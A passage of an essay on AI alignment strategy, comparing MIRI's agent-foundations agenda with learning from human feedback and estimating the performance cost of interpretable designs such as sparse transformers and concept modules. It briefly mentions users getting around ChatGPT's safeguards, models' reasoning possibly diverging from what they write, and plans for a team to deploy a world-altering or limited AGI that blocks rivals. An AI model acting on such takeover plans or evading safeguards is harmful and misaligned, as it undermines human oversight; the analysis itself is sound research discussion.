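Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better partly because fewer people had criticised it. MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Several people had looked at Christiano's approach and thought of objections but hadn't written them down. Each might consider their own objection manageable without knowing how many others there were. Dai also noticed that Christiano had revised one of his posts by the end of 2016 to say that some parts of the problem looked harder than he had thought.

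Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. Dewey thought people had scrutinised the *reasons* for pursuing HRAD much less than its technical problems. He found Christiano's reasons more solid, even though only Christiano was giving them. Dai's warning was still a good one, since an approach that few people have examined should get a less certain estimate and might turn out better or worse than it looks.

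Another reader suggested that HRAD would be more attractive if takeoff was sudden and people had only one attempt. Dewey didn't agree that HRAD was the more principled approach even then. He preferred to aim for a system that people could correct, and worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would be riskier. Karnofsky had made much the same objection to the Singularity Institute's plan in 2012.

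### What the percentages imply

These are Dewey's four estimates. He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI | 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, if people did little other alignment research | 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, once other research is counted | 10% |

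If HRAD can help only by applying to the systems people build, then Dewey's 20% chance that it helps and 25% chance that it applies imply an 80% chance that it helps if it applies. Most of his doubt was therefore about whether it would apply.

He didn't explain how he got from 20% to 10%, and a simple calculation, which is not his, gives a lower number. If 75% is the chance that the rival approach works, and HRAD adds nothing when it does, then HRAD matters only in the other 25% of cases. If its chance of helping in those cases is still 20%, the overall chance is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%.

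To reach 10%, at least one of these assumptions has to change. HRAD might have a 40% chance of helping when the rival fails, which gives 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%, but then the two would not be independent. Or HRAD might still have a 20% chance of helping when the rival fails, and about a 7% chance when the rival works, which adds the missing five percentage points. Dewey's essay gives some support to both possibilities. He said that finding serious problems with learning to reason from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD, and he also thought that parts of HRAD might be prerequisites for that approach. He may not have meant the 75% as a chance of success, since he attached it to the claim that other research looked more promising.

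The 10% is also conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, and Dewey did not estimate how likely that was. If HRAD had a one-in-five chance of maturing in time, for example, the chance that it would both mature and significantly help would be 2%.

### Why he still wanted to fund it

Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some HRAD work. Some of his reasons were those behind the 2016 grant, such as MIRI's early work on AI risk and the likelihood that others would neglect HRAD. MIRI's researchers were also much more optimistic than he was, and he thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. And MIRI could expand with more money alone, whereas other AI safety projects had usually needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well.

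On the other side, Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD was less useful for this because it appealed to so few AI researchers. He concluded that MIRI was already about the right size. At that size, it could keep producing evidence about whether HRAD applied to real systems, and other researchers could find the work and take it up. He was ambivalent about funding MIRI to do more.

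One reader thought that everyone available should work on a subject if it had a 10% chance of being instrumental in averting catastrophe. But the 10% measured the value of a finished theory, not what extra researchers could achieve, and the same people might do more good working on something else. Another reader pointed out that Good Ventures had plenty of money and few good AI safety projects to spend it on. This is a better argument for a larger grant, because Good Ventures could then fund MIRI without taking money from the research Dewey preferred.

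### How the rival has fared

By 2026 the best-known product of research on learning from people was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, which later used it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's labellers had preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size trained without it. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought that events had vindicated Christiano's expectation that people could approach AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, but that the engineering had immediately diverged from the theory meant to make it safe. RLHF is also much less than Dewey had in mind, since it rewards answers that people like and he wanted people to approve the reasoning.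 *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes models as becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes, and adds that developers still haven't fully solved problems such as resisting inputs designed to make a model misbehave. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is more hopeful than its author would have been five years earlier, largely because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but still puts the work at only about 10–20% done. Dewey was right that learning from people would suit the AI that companies went on to build, but it remains uncertain whether this approach can make an AI safe when it is much more powerful than its teachers.

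## How advanced AI was in fact built

MIRI hoped that basic research would change which kind of AI came first. Since 2012, each major advance has instead moved more of the reasoning into neural networks. The designers know how they trained these networks but mostly don't know how the networks produce their answers.

### From photographs to agents

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs relied on features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large neural network in a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

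The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers. It trained on 1.2 million photographs for less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its designers chose the arrangement of its layers and knew exactly how training adjusted the numbers. They could see that the first layer had learned to detect edges and patches of colour. But they had written no rules for telling a leopard from a jaguar, and they couldn't explain how the later layers did it.

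AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looks closer to what MIRI hoped for, because its programmers understood the tree search that supplied much of its strength. DeepMind's figures for AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, show roughly how much the search contributed. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when the network chose moves without looking ahead, a gap that implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. But the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The network had learned by imitating the results of the search, so training had moved some of the reasoning from the transparent search into the opaque network.

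GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had no tree search. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, nearly 3,000 times as many as the 2012 network, and it trained by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A short program uses the network to produce the next piece of text, adds it to the end, and repeats. In Taylor's terms, this loop is about all of the top-level reasoning. Yet when OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in their test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Nobody had written a procedure for adding or could say which one the network used.

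The agents of 2026 use networks of the same general kind, with more training. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code that has to pass tests, and reward it for correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which has probably sped up AI progress, as Tillman (2026) argues in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*. An agent also has a wrapper, an ordinary program that runs the model's commands and shows it the results. People wrote and understand the wrapper and the tests, but the model decides what to try, when to give up, and whether the job is finished. The process of choosing actions by their consequences therefore happens inside the network, as Taylor's argument predicted. People can read the model's written reasoning, which MIRI hadn't planned on, though it may not match what the network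 computes.

Agents also work on real files, websites and machines. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that Deep Blue and AlphaGo reasoned only about a board, and that some difficulties of alignment don't arise until a system reasons about the real world. He admitted that he couldn't say precisely what that meant, but the distinction fairly describes what has changed since AlphaGo.

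### Prosaic AI and the bitter lesson

Christiano had described this outcome in 2016. He called an AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, for example by training known kinds of neural network with far more computing power. He thought the chance of this was more than 10%, and argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

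One of Christiano's reasons was that researchers could start immediately, because they could already write code that might produce such an AGI if run with enough computing power. They didn't know every detail of the eventual system, but Christiano put a limit on how much this could slow them down. If the most likely version of some crucial detail has a one-in-four chance of being right, researchers who assume that version will be working on the right problem a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as productive.

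Some people at MIRI thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that this was very hard to establish, because it meant ruling out every solution that anyone might think of. If it was true, he wanted strong evidence, and he suspected that AI researchers wouldn't seriously move towards another approach without it. Anyone who wanted a different kind of AI to come first therefore had good reason to look for such evidence. MIRI had arguments for its pessimism but nothing close to a proof, and the field didn't change course.

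Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained the history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls, and someone overtakes them with a general method that uses more computation. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the mistake to researchers planning as if the available computing power were fixed. If its price halves every two years, the same money buys only 1.4 times as much after one year, but about 1,000 times as much after 20.

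Sutton's lesson doesn't necessarily refute HRAD. His two winning methods were search and learning, and both can be well-understood algorithms at the top level. A theory of how to search or learn well would be compatible with his lesson if it could use more computation. One critic has compared MIRI to Cyc, a project that spent decades writing common sense into a computer by hand, but MIRI wasn't trying to write down facts about the world or rules for playing Go.

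The lesson counts against MIRI in another way. Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, including simple ways to think about other agents. Reflective oracles are one such way. His examples also suggest that a method nobody fully understands will beat one with a better theory behind it if the first improves with scale and the second doesn't.

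### MIRI's changes of plan

In 2016, MIRI announced an agenda of eight problems to prepare for the possibility that AGI would come from machine learning, and planned to spend about half its research time on them. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk from the same year, Taylor assumed that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades and still rely heavily on something like deep learning. Taylor wasn't confident of this, but thought this scenario deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

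One of the eight problems was getting a system to notice when its training hasn't settled a question. A program that has seen only house cats and dogs can't know whether to call a lion a cat, so it should ask. An existing method keeps several hypotheses that fit the data so far, and asks a person whenever they disagree by more than a set amount. It provably works without asking too often if the hypotheses are simple enough, but only if one of them is exactly right, and no hypothesis that fits inside a computer is exactly right about the whole universe.

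Taylor was trying to rely on a weaker condition, related to the grain of truth in the work on reflective oracles. The system's starting beliefs could be wrong, as long as they gave every possibility at least some fixed fraction of its correct probability. If the fraction is 1/100, a possibility whose correct probability is 50% must get at least 0.5%. Early results suggested that a system that met this condition could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings. This work applied MIRI's style of theory to learned systems and didn't require anyone to replace deep learning.

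In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions, and Taylor left. These directions, which Soares described the following year, were MIRI's most direct attempt to build a transparent alternative to existing kinds of AI system. They included a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation that would replace gradient descent and be designed from the start for transparency and alignment. Soares thought that even major progress on making existing systems more robust wouldn't be enough, because an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI's programmers wrote much of the new code in Haskell, a language well suited to mathematical reasoning about programs.

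Taylor's talk had set the goal that a safe system shouldn't need significantly more computing power than its competitors, but the 2018 plan dropped that goal. Soares wanted foundations that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, but he wasn't trying to match machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. He said the new algorithms wouldn't be classifying images any time soon.

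MIRI also decided to keep most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained that MIRI couldn't tell in advance whether a theory of alignment would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which gives each number a lower and an upper limit, keeps track of errors without making computers any faster, so publishing a theory like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. MIRI's researchers also found that they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about whether their ideas were safe to publish.

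Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to hire people, get criticism and raise money. It also made it harder to influence the field, because engineers wouldn't leave gradient descent for a theory that they weren't allowed to see and that couldn't yet do anything they needed. Soares accepted that the findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI, but he wanted to wait until MIRI had reduced them to something clear, or until a sufficiently careful project asked for them.

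Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares judged that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he was sure progress had been too slow for the time available. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI continued its older research in parallel, including Garrabrant's framework for describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. Since the main project was mostly unpublished, outsiders can't easily tell which of Soares's three explanations is right.

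In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. Some of its staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and these models made it more plausible that somebody could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. The public and politicians, meanwhile, had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing hope, relatively speaking, for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. By May, MIRI (2024) was also putting research on technical governance ahead of research on alignment.

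MIRI had wanted the first AGI to be a different kind of AI, and now it mostly wanted to stop the existing kind from becoming AGI. This change is strong evidence of what MIRI thought of its bet, but weaker evidence that theory can't work. One reader of the announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The reader pointed out that physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, and that progress seemed impossible mainly because they had the wrong concepts.

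### A very small effort

MIRI had a budget of about $2 million in 2016 and spent about $7.4 million in 2020. According to *What just happened?*, OpenAI used 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips to train GPT-3. At roughly $10,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $100 million, or 50 times MIRI's 2016 budget. In the first nine months of 2025, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth.

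The third claim has not had an entirely fair test, since a handful of mathematicians failing to redirect a huge industry is weak evidence about what thousands of them could have done. But deep learning had started to work before most of the money arrived. In 2012, three people using two graphics cards won the competition that changed computer vision. MIRI could easily have afforded the same hardware, but it had no comparable result and never claimed that logical induction was one.

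### The advisers' forecast after ten years

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and this now looks much more likely than it did then. Every serious contender to build AGI uses deep learning, and in an autumn 2023 poll the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years, or around 2032, though one person said 52 years.

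Open Philanthropy didn't consider this the most likely outcome at the time. Yudkowsky complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that as late as 2020 its estimates centred on AGI being about 30 years away. A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed with the figure, but replied that Open Philanthropy had seen a non-trivial chance of AGI within two decades and had put a lot of effort into preparing for it when hardly anyone else did. The advisers' forecast about HRAD was also useful because it covered a case that most people were ignoring.

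The other half of the forecast, that HRAD wouldn't help in that case, has held up so far. MIRI's accounts of its work in 2020 and 2024 don't mention anyone using logical inductors or reflective oracles to make a deployed model safer. Dewey's 25% chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI depended largely on such AI being unlike the machine learning of 2017, so by his own reasoning the estimate should now be lower. But somebody may still find a use for the theory, and it might help most with systems more capable than today's.

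### Did MIRI mean to build the AGI itself?

A group that wants to change which kind of AI comes first can either persuade others to build it differently or build its own before they do. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that MIRI originally intended to build its own, and describes a plan, still current around 2013, for MIRI to create a world-altering Friendly AI. MIRI's director at the time wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent, doing this.

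Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disputed that this was MIRI's plan in the years he knew it. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. As he understood it, they wanted to make progress on alignment, create a large public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Taylor recalled conversations at MIRI about using a limited AGI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, but was unsure how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. Dai thinks different people there had different plans, and Yudkowsky was the most eager to build something. This seems the most likely explanation, but MIRI's years of secrecy make it hard to confirm.

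Dai mainly argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. Cryptographers have published proofs that their systems were secure, and other experts have checked them, but years later somebody discovered that the proofs relied on false assumptions. A small team working quickly and in secret would be in a much worse position. A cautious team would never be confident enough to switch its AGI on, so only a reckless one would do it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that somebody was going to build AGI sooner or later, and that any other project would have the same problems. Ngo has defended MIRI on the grounds that it set out to solve the theory first, rather than put a lot of money and computing power into something it didn't understand, and that it didn't build anything when it couldn't solve the theory.

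Dai also blames MIRI for encouraging its rivals. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes attributes this to MIRI's publicity, not to its plan to build anything, and notes that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. MIRI may well have affected when AGI arrives, but there is no sign that it affected what kind of AGI it will be.

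*What just happened?* says that other people who worried about alignment had a much bigger effect. Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, led the work to scale up GPT-3, and justified it partly by saying that alignment researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Some researchers joined the work on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet, because they thought looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. One reader objected that this may not have been an avoidable mistake, since improving AI was much easier than aligning it. The episode suggests that a few dozen determined people can influence how AI develops, but it is much easier when their work also makes a better product.

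### Using theory on an AGI that somebody else built

Ngo accepts that Christiano's prosaic forecast was right, but he still thinks theory is useful. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. Ngo is now excited about agent foundations because he thinks companies could build an AGI without understanding intelligence, and other people could use a theory of intelligence to align it.

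This version of the hope no longer depends on changing which kind of AI comes first, but the theory now has to work on whatever network a company has trained. One mathematician, who came up with the main result about programs that cooperate by finding proofs, told Ngo that agent foundations had little connection to the AI that people were developing and was "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

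The success of deep learning doesn't show whether MIRI was right about the danger. Soares wrote in 2018 that people could probably reach AGI without understanding what they were doing, just as evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Christiano agreed that people wouldn't know how to align a prosaic AGI, and warned that building one wouldn't necessarily teach them. Unlike MIRI, he thought they might well find out if they worked on it.

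Some people still want the kind of assurance that MIRI sought. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes Sequent, a new alignment organisation that hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people. Sequent doubts that the experimental work at AI companies can give anyone confidence, before they train a superintelligence, that things will go well. Ideally, it would like people to build superintelligence only after they have developed a method for doing so and a proof that the result would be safe. But it thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away, and expects to settle for much less.

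## What legibility costs in performance

A company that knew how to build an understandable AI would still want to know what it would give up by doing so. A safer or more legible design is competitive to the extent that its performance and cost come close to those of the best alternative. Christiano has pointed out that you can easily avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, but it is hard to avoid the danger without giving up most of the benefits.

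If legibility reduces performance only slightly, a cautious company can accept the loss and stay in business. If the loss is large, the most capable AI will probably come from whoever is willing to take the biggest risk. The builders of a legible design might be far enough ahead to keep their lead anyway, or their rivals might agree to hold back too, for example under a treaty, but both become less likely as the loss grows.

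Insisting on legible reasoning means giving up capabilities as well as computing power. Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Building the accelerator would mean relying on opaque reasoning. But if you refuse, you give up everything that the AI could do for reasons people don't understand, while a less careful competitor keeps those abilities.

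### Guesses about the size of the penalty

In 2016 MIRI described most of its work as an attempt to give the field ideas, so that the developers of the first general AI could choose among designs more understandable and reliable than any then possible. This would be easiest if the better-understood designs also performed better. A commenter on *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* recalled Soares comparing the insight MIRI hoped for to Pearl's work on causal diagrams.

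As Dai understood MIRI's plan, its AI could be worse than its rivals in many areas if it was good enough in a few important ones to give its builders a decisive lead. Opaque designs are hard to compete with safely, because you can't copy what they do without copying dangers you don't understand. Dai hoped that theory might draw the whole field toward more legible designs, so that careful developers wouldn't have to compete with opaque ones.

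Christiano preferred not to count on a decisive lead, and aimed for a very small penalty. He wanted a recipe that would turn the ingredients of an ordinary AI project, such as its hardware and training algorithm, into an aligned AI that was about as capable. Ideally, the extra cost would grow more slowly than the project's budget. Suppose a $1 million project needs $100,000 of extra work, and that amount grows with the square root of the budget. A $100 million project would then need $1 million of extra work, so the penalty would fall from 10% to 1%.

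Christiano didn't expect such a recipe to exist for every kind of AI, and wanted people to take special care with the exceptions. Dai objected that combining two kinds of AI that each had a recipe could produce one that had none. Christiano planned to deal with the combinations people were most likely to use.

The reader who mentioned Pearl was the most pessimistic, and expected dauntingly large trade-offs between safety and performance to persist. If so, a careful project could compete only if it was already ahead. None of these people had measured the performance penalty, which was hard to do with so few legible systems.

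### Hand-written and learned chess evaluation

Stockfish, a free, volunteer-run chess program, allows an unusually clean measurement of how legibility affects performance. It searches through possible moves and replies, much as Shannon described, and scores the positions where it stops with an evaluation function. Until 2020 people wrote this function by hand. It added up points for features that chess players recognise, such as extra pieces, a safe king and well-placed pawns.

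In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. It had about 10 million adjustable numbers and had learned to predict the scores Stockfish gave positions after searching further ahead. The program still searched in a way its developers understood. In 60,000 fast games against the old version, the new one won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the points, an advantage of about 93 Elo, even though the network was slower to run and the program therefore examined fewer positions. The developers kept the hand-written function for some lopsided positions until 2023.

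The old version could already beat any human easily, so its readable evaluation was good enough for almost every practical purpose. But people who want the strongest chess program compare programs with each other, and they don't care that the weaker one is still superhuman. An AI company with close competitors is in much the same position.

The result is partly good for legibility, because the strongest design still included the search. A part that people understand can remain if it makes good use of more computing power, as we would also expect from the bitter lesson. But chess is a favourable case. Its rules are exact and short, so the programmers could write the search without learning anything about the world.

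### Tables whose columns mean something

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people often accept opaque models and gain nothing in return. She was mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions based on tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as a person's age.

One example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can take more than 130 pieces of information into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicted that someone would be arrested within two years if they were:

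- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences

Newer tests partly support Rudin. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues published a comparison of seven interpretable methods with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The interpretable methods fit a curve to each column of data and add up the results, so a person can see exactly how a factor such as age affects a prediction.

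But opaque methods are improving too. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows of data, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning. Most of those earlier methods were fairly opaque themselves, so this doesn't directly measure the performance lost to interpretability, but it suggests that the loss may be growing.

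Rudin's argument works best for tables of data, where somebody has already chosen useful columns and measured them. A photograph is a grid of coloured dots that mean little individually, and most of the work is finding the concepts that matter. An AGI would have to do this constantly, so we can't learn much about AGI from evidence about tables.

### Language models with most of their connections removed

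Language models are a closer comparison. The most thorough attempt to make one legible from the inside came from OpenAI. A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost all the weights are nonzero, and the network tends to spread each concept over many parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in their sparsest models.

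Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the model depended on that circuit.

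The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the detected mark and copies its type to the place where the quoted text should end.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average, and their tests confirmed that the complete model made mistakes on long nested lists. Such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. MIRI had hoped that understanding a system would let researchers predict its failures in this way.

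Each of the three circuits studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had been picked for looking simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to find out how much of a model people could understand without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule describing when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. It failed if restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered more than 25% of the effect.

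| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| A dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but even in the best model, about 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule for when they mattered. Where there was such a rule, it didn't fully explain what the weight does.

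Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies large, regular blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion otherwise, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones or to reach the frontier. They also had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both the extra computation and the size limit as unsolved problems.

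### Language models built around named concepts

A network loses much less performance if only its last step is made legible and most of the rest is left alone. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), it was the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. GPT-3, released in 2020, was about 22 times larger.

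Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how they built it. They first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. They then trained a program to label text with these concepts, and used it on more than a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Steerling-8B, a concept module sits between the main network and the output. It divides the network's internal state into known concepts from the library, unknown concepts that the network found for itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then a simple sum:

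score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

A user can therefore see exactly how much each concept added to the score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model with and without it, varying the computing power by a factor of about 1,000. They report that the module caused only a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, which describe how quickly a model improves with more computing power. They conclude that the loss in performance from interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

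That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a fixed difference in exponents produces a performance gap that grows with computing power. Suppose a model's prediction error is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁰ without the module and *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸ with it, where *C* is the amount of computing power. (These exponents are invented for illustration.) Every thousandfold increase in *C* would then raise the legible model's error relative to the ordinary model's by another 1.4%. That growth might be too slow to matter.

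On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison is less informative than the controlled one, because the other models differed in many ways besides the concept module. Some or all of the gap may be due to Steerling's shorter training.

The bigger question is how much legibility the module provides, since it makes up only about 4% of the model. The rest is a neural network that determines which concepts apply, and nobody knows how. If Steerling-8B writes that a contract is invalid, a user might learn that a concept such as "contract law" contributed to the choice of words, but not how the model reached its conclusion. In Taylor's terms, most of the reasoning is still in the subsystem.

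Even the last step is only partly in terms that people chose. Suppose a word gets 2 points from known concepts, which have human-written names, 3 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues' measure of how much the module explains would be 5/6, or 83%, because it counts both known and unknown concepts. The known concepts would account for only a third. Their measures of interpretability improved as the models got larger, including a measure of whether the words most strongly tied to a concept fit its name. This is encouraging, since they hadn't directly trained the models to match words to names.

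### A cost example

Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, so GPT-3 is a natural example. Training a dense model takes roughly six operations per weight per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. On H100s running at 40% of their top speed and rented for $2 an hour each, this takes about 221,000 chip-hours and costs about $440,000.

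We can also express the penalty as the lead a developer would need to make up for it. If better algorithms and cheaper chips halve the cost of any given level of ability each year, a developer whose design costs twice as much needs a one-year lead to match its rivals on the same budget.

| Design | Training cost | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $0.44 million | None |
| Concept module that adds 4% to the cost | $0.46 million | 3 weeks |
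| Sparse model, 100 times the cost | $44 million | 6.6 years |
| Sparse model, 1,000 times the cost | $440 million | 10 years |

The figure for the concept module leaves out the cost of labelling a trillion tokens and any loss of ability. The figures for sparse models assume that the penalty stays the same at a much larger size and that someone works out how to keep a model that large legible.

A big AI company could afford $44 million, or even $440 million, for a model to study. It couldn't easily sell such a model, because the penalty also applies to every answer. If an answer from the ordinary model costs a tenth of a cent, one from the sparse model costs between 10 cents and a dollar. The sparse equivalent of a frontier model that costs $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. So Christiano's hope for a small penalty looks realistic when only the last step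 is legible, but the pessimistic reader has been right so far about models that are legible throughout.

### Proving things about an opaque system

Another proposal is to let the AI stay opaque and surround it with things that people can inspect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this guaranteed safe AI. Their co-authors include Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The approach has three components:

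- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Like the agent that Fallenstein and Soares studied in 2014, this design relies on checking proofs. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People therefore need to understand the checker, but not the AI or even the proof.

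They do need a good world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a legible world model may be easier to build than a legible AI. Chess is an example, because its rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. Stockfish's programmers could write out the rules completely, but they got better results when they stopped trying to write out what makes a position good.

The argument for giving up some performance for a guarantee resembles MIRI's old argument against relying on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

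Proponents hope that guarantees would eventually take little effort. A company has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, which tempts it to cut corners. A good specification and verification method could serve many models, so most of the work would be done only once. But how much work that is depends heavily on the task.

One example is translating a program from C into Rust, which prevents many common security holes. The specification is that the new program must do the same thing as the old one and avoid certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model only has to cover the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI that decides which DNA sequences are safe for a laboratory to make. Its world model has to describe how molecular structures cause disease, and nobody has a complete theory of this. A general-purpose assistant would need a model of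 almost everything its advice might affect.

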